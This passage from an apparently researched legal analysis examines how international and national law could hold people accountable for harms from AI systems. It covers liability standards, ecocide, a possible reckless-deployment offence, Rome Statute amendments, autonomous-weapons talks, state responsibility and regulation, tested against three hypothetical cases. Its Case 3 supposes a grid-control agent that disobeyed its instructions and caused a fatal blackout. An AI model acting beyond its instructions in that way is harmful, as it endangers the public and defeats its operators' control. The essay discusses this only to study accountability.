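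Liability without fault is also harder to justify when the penalty is prison rather than damages. A blasting company that pays for a neighbour's broken windows can go back to work the next day, and its owner is not considered a criminal. If the ICC also required no fault, a developer who had taken every known precaution could go to prison alongside one who had taken none. Swart, who favours liability without fault for autonomous agents, concedes that it has so far been "anathema" to international criminal justice. Defenders can reply that people who choose an ultrahazardous activity accept its terms in advance, which is a good argument for making a company pay but a poor one for imprisoning its staff.

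### Ecocide

The proposed crime of ecocide, the severe destruction of the environment, is the nearest model for a core crime based on risk. Like releasing an AI system, polluting is often part of an ordinary business that nobody runs in order to hurt people. An expert panel convened by the campaign group Stop Ecocide International wrote the best-known definition in 2021. According to a comment on the ICC Forum, it requires an unlawful or wanton act committed with "knowledge that there is a substantial likelihood" of environmental harm that is severe and either widespread or long-lasting.

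A "substantial likelihood" is well below virtual certainty. The act must be wanton, meaning done with "reckless disregard for damage which would be clearly excessive" compared with the expected social and economic benefits, so the crime does not cover every factory and motorway. The definition does not require an armed conflict, an attack on civilians or a policy of attacking them. As worded, it does not require the damage to occur either.

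Vanuatu, Samoa and Fiji proposed adding ecocide to the Rome Statute in September 2024, but the ICC's member states have not adopted the proposal. According to the ICC Forum comment, twelve countries already punish ecocide or comparable harm, including Belgium, where the maximum sentence is 20 years. Prosecutors in Ukraine are investigating Russian commanders for ecocide over the destruction of the Oskil dam.

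The blackout in Case 3 would not be ecocide. Severe damage can include grave effects on human life, but it must be damage to the environment, which does not include a power grid. If the agent had opened a dam's gates and flooded a valley, a prosecutor could charge ecocide but might still lose. The safety team's memo described a serious accident as a real possibility but not the most likely outcome, and a defence lawyer would argue that this falls short of a substantial likelihood. The memo also warned of an accident at one customer, not of widespread damage.

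The ICC Forum comment supports the new crime but argues that it is unlikely to change corporate behaviour much, because the Court would still have to trace the harm to particular leaders. Leaders are liable for crimes committed through an organisation only if its members obey almost automatically, and a plant manager who can refuse or resign does not fit that description well. Tracing harm to leaders is less of a problem with AI developers, because a few people often decide whether to release a model, and in Case 3 the chief executive made that decision.

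### A crime of dangerous AI development

In 2017 the philosopher Catriona McKinnon proposed a broader offence, "postericide", which would punish intentional or reckless conduct that could bring about the near extinction of humanity. Releasing an AI system that its developer believed had a 10% chance of killing nearly everyone would be a strong candidate, but a blackout that kills 6,000 people would fall far short of that threshold.

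Lawmakers could model a narrower AI offence on ecocide. It might punish anyone who releases an AI system knowing that it is substantially likely to cause mass death, if the risk is clearly excessive compared with the expected benefit. But "substantial likelihood" sets the same bar whether the danger is a hundred deaths or a hundred million. Most people would think it far worse to impose a 10% chance of the second than a 50% chance of the first. A test of "serious and unjustified risk" would be better because a court could weigh the size of the harm as well as its probability. However, judges would then have to estimate how many lives a new model might save through medical research and decide how much risk that justifies.

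An offence of this kind could apply as soon as the system is released, whether or not anyone dies, so prosecutors could act on a near miss. But they would have to prove a probability that experts dispute and no court can check, whereas a disaster at least shows that it was possible.

The best objection to a recklessness offence is that it could weaken the evidence needed to prove it. In Case 3, the document most likely to convict the chief executive is the safety team's memo. If the offence existed, lawyers at every developer would want to review such memos before they were sent, and the next one might say "some residual uncertainty" instead of "a real possibility". A recklessness offence would therefore work best alongside a rule that makes developers test for particular dangers and report the results to a regulator, because that would leave them less room to choose their words.

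A ban avoids this difficulty because it makes the conduct itself the crime. If the law forbids building a certain type of system, a prosecutor has to prove that the defendant knew what they were building, but not that they knew what it would do, so Article 30 would be no obstacle. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a national ban in the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). The objection in that title is that the bill would criminalize existing AI. A ban's reach depends entirely on its definition, and traits that would make a system dangerous in combination may each be present in products people already use. A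 ban also would not cover Case 3 unless the grid agent met the definition, and nothing about that agent suggests superintelligence.

### What an amendment takes

Any member state can propose an amendment under Article 121 of the Rome Statute. The UN Secretary-General circulates the text, and after at least three months the Assembly of member states decides by majority whether to take it up. If the Assembly cannot reach consensus, adoption requires a two-thirds majority of all members, currently 84 of 125. States must then ratify the amendment, under rules that depend on which article it changes.

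Amending Article 30 to let the Court convict for recklessness generally would need ratification by seven-eighths of the members, or 110 states. The amendment would then bind all members, though any that had not accepted it could leave at once. That many ratifications are very hard to get. In 2015 the Assembly agreed to delete Article 124, which lets a new member opt out of war crimes jurisdiction for seven years. Hardly anyone objects to the deletion, but a decade later it was still far short of the ratifications it needed.

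Amendments to the articles that list and define the crimes follow a different rule and take effect only for members that accept them. The Court may not try a new crime committed by a national of a member that has not accepted the amendment, or on that member's territory. Since Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", a new crime can include its own standard of fault. Adding an offence of reckless deployment would therefore be easier than lowering the standard for murder.

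The easier procedure has a drawback for AI. When members added weapons to the list of war crimes in 2010 and 2017, they declared that states outside the Court would have the same protection as members that had not accepted the change. If they repeated this for an AI offence, the Court could not try an American executive even if the deaths were in London and Paris. If they did not, the Court could try Americans but not nationals of members that had declined the amendment, and the American government would object.

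### Guilt, legality and the label

Three objections come up against nearly all these proposals, but they have different force against each.

The principle of personal guilt holds that courts should punish people only for wrongs they are to blame for. According to Just Security, American criminal law usually punishes only deliberate conduct, with some exceptions for accidents. The principle is a very strong objection to strict liability. It is a weaker objection to negligence, since a careless person could have done better, and the Rome Statute already allows courts to convict commanders who should have known of their troops' crimes. It hardly applies to recklessness, as in Case 3, where the chief executive read and understood the warning but put the schedule first.

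The principle of legality is mainly an objection to judges stretching existing crimes. A properly adopted amendment applies only to later conduct, so defendants could not object that it was retroactive, but they could still object that it was vague. "Unjustified risk" gives an engineer much less guidance than "do not use poison", and a court could reasonably ask for more detail, such as a list of tests that a developer must run before release.

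The worry about weakening the label "international crime" is harder to answer because it concerns the label's purpose. Supporters of an ecocide crime want the label for its moral force, which is also what others want to protect. The ICC Forum comment argues that the label would express how wrong it is to destroy the environment. But a court cannot make people feel that an act is horrific just by using the label. If many people regard the defendant as an unlucky manager, the conviction may lower their opinion of the Court without persuading them that the crime is serious.

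States could avoid much of this dispute by writing a separate treaty. In the 1970 Hague convention on aircraft hijacking, they agreed to punish hijackers under their own laws, and either to extradite a suspect found on their territory or to put the case before their own prosecutors. The convention doesn't require them to decide whether hijacking belongs in the same category as genocide. A treaty on the reckless release of dangerous AI could work in the same way, without amending the Rome Statute under Article 121 or adding to the ICC's workload. The states where the developers are based, or at least the states they travel to, would still have to join.

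### The talks on autonomous weapons

The most advanced negotiations in this area concern autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. On 4 September 2026, its group of government experts agreed on a report containing elements for a future instrument, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains.

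The experts have agreed principles on individual responsibility, but their draft from the previous December contains no new offence or standard of fault. That draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provides that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and should be considered across a weapon's whole life cycle. States "must ensure individual accountability" in accordance with their existing obligations, and must have ways to investigate incidents. They "should" also provide training and understandable controls. A delegate at the later talks, quoted in an unofficial United Nations transcript, welcomed the clause about machines, so it was evidently still in the text.

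Even the word "must" may add little. According to a second United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate agreed to the report in September on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations and that "must" only reflected existing ones. By contrast, *Statement on Box V* (2026), from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, argued that accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

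The treaty's Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported or were open to a binding instrument, but the conference works by consensus and the United States and Russia were opposed. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure to agree a clear and immediate mandate, while the Swiss hosts called the result a significant step forward.

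For Case 1, the most useful rule in the December draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. The system would count as an autonomous weapon even though the operator could cancel a launch. The group's chair explained in September that the definition depends on what a system can do, and this one could select and strike a building by itself. The commander might have broken the rule on day eight by removing the approval step without knowing how the system treated converted buildings.

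Breaking such a rule would not automatically be a war crime. The Rome Statute's clause on inherently indiscriminate weapons applies only to weapons that are subject to a comprehensive prohibition and listed in an annex, which states have never adopted. ICC prosecutors would therefore need an amendment as well as a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

### Making states pay

Under the law of state responsibility, the attacking state in Case 1 would owe reparation if its air force had failed to take feasible precautions. A court could find such a failure by looking at the air force as a whole. The annex in the ministry's files, the two errors in the first week and the missing approval step would all count against the state, even though no single person knew about all three.

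The main weakness of state responsibility is enforcement. The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, can hear a claim only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda in 1999 over its invasion and won in 2005, but the court did not set the compensation, $325 million, until 2022. Families can rarely sue a foreign state themselves. In 2012 the same court held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes.

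Crootof's idea of "war torts" is meant to fill this gap. In 2016 she proposed holding states responsible for serious violations of the laws of war by their autonomous weapons, even if nobody was criminally liable. In 2022 she extended the proposal to lawful strikes that harm civilians, so the families in Case 1 would not have to prove that anybody had done wrong.

This fits Case 1 better than any criminal charge does. It would also give the defence ministry's accountants a reason to care about a 3% error rate, which is currently outside their responsibility. A rich army might treat the payments as a price for killing civilians and carry on as before, but at the moment it often pays nothing. The more serious objection is that states would have to agree to pay, and those that fight most often have the least reason to agree.

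State responsibility is much less useful in the other cases. The persecuting government in Case 2 owes reparation to the people it is detaining but will not pay. In Case 3 neither company is part of a state, so the neighbouring countries would have to show that some government had failed in its own duty, for example by ignoring warnings about how the electricity company ran its control room. War torts do not apply in peacetime.

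### National criminal law and regulation

Killing people through gross carelessness is already a crime in many countries, and prosecutors do not have to prove a policy or an attack on a civilian population. In Case 3, that makes manslaughter the most realistic criminal charge. The countries that lost power could investigate the electricity company straight away, and could also request the extradition of the developer's chief executive. The United States, for example, refuses to surrender its citizens to the ICC but regularly extradites people to other countries for ordinary crimes, if there is a treaty and the conduct is a crime in both countries. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* argues for charging the company too, since a conviction hurts its shareholders and officers.

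Regulators can act before anyone dies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the US Congress has three major proposals on frontier AI before it, and all three would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Case 3 involved almost exactly this kind of action, and under the Act the developer could not avoid liability by showing that the agent had disobeyed its instructions. But the bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, none of the three proposals is law, and it is unclear whether victims in other countries could rely on them.

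Some evidence suggests that ordinary enforcement changes how companies behave. The ICC Forum comment cites research on American water pollution, which found that violations across a state fell by about two-thirds in the year after a regulator fined one plant. Nearly all of the improvement came from other plants, whose managers had seen that the regulator was serious. The effect stopped at the state border. An international court that tries a handful of people each decade, none of them from the software industry, is unlikely to have a similar effect on software companies.

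Regulation has gaps where the core crimes matter most. For example, the EU's AI Act does not cover military systems, so it would not help the families in Case 1. Export law is more useful in Case 2. Since 2021, EU governments have been able to require a licence for surveillance technology that a buyer may use for internal repression, even if it is not on the usual control list. If the developer's home state had such a law and applied it to the adapted model, officials could have stopped the work in June, after the testimony appeared, without proving what anyone at the company intended. But they would have had to notice the contract and be willing to offend a customer government.

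### What each route offers in the three cases

The table assumes that states had adopted each change before the events and that a court or regulator had jurisdiction.

| Route | Case 1: the school | Case 2: the list | Case 3: the blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recklessness for existing core crimes | Might reach the commander, and possibly the liaison engineer | Adds little, since the chief executive already knew of the detentions | Nothing, because the blackout fits no core crime |
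| Negligence for existing core crimes | Could also reach the procurement official | Could reach staff who ignored public reports | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Strict liability for ultrahazardous attacks | Reaches the commander if the system qualifies | Nothing | Nothing, because nobody attacked the grid |
| Ecocide | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless the agent had damaged the environment |
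| New offence of reckless AI deployment | Could reach the commander | Poor fit, since the ministry used the system deliberately | Best international charge against the chief executive, though the memo may not show a high enough risk |
| Binding treaty on autonomous weapons | Clearer duties to test and limit the system, but no automatic crime | Nothing | Nothing |
| State responsibility and war torts | Compensation for the families, if the attacking state agrees to pay | A right to reparation that the ministry's government will ignore | Possible claims against a state that failed to supervise; war torts do not apply |
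| National criminal law | Depends mostly on the attacking state's own prosecutors | Complicity charges in the developer's home state | Manslaughter charges, where the law allows them |
| AI regulation and export controls | Little, where the law exempts military systems | Could stop the supply within months | Could delay the release or withdraw the agent, and might secure compensation |
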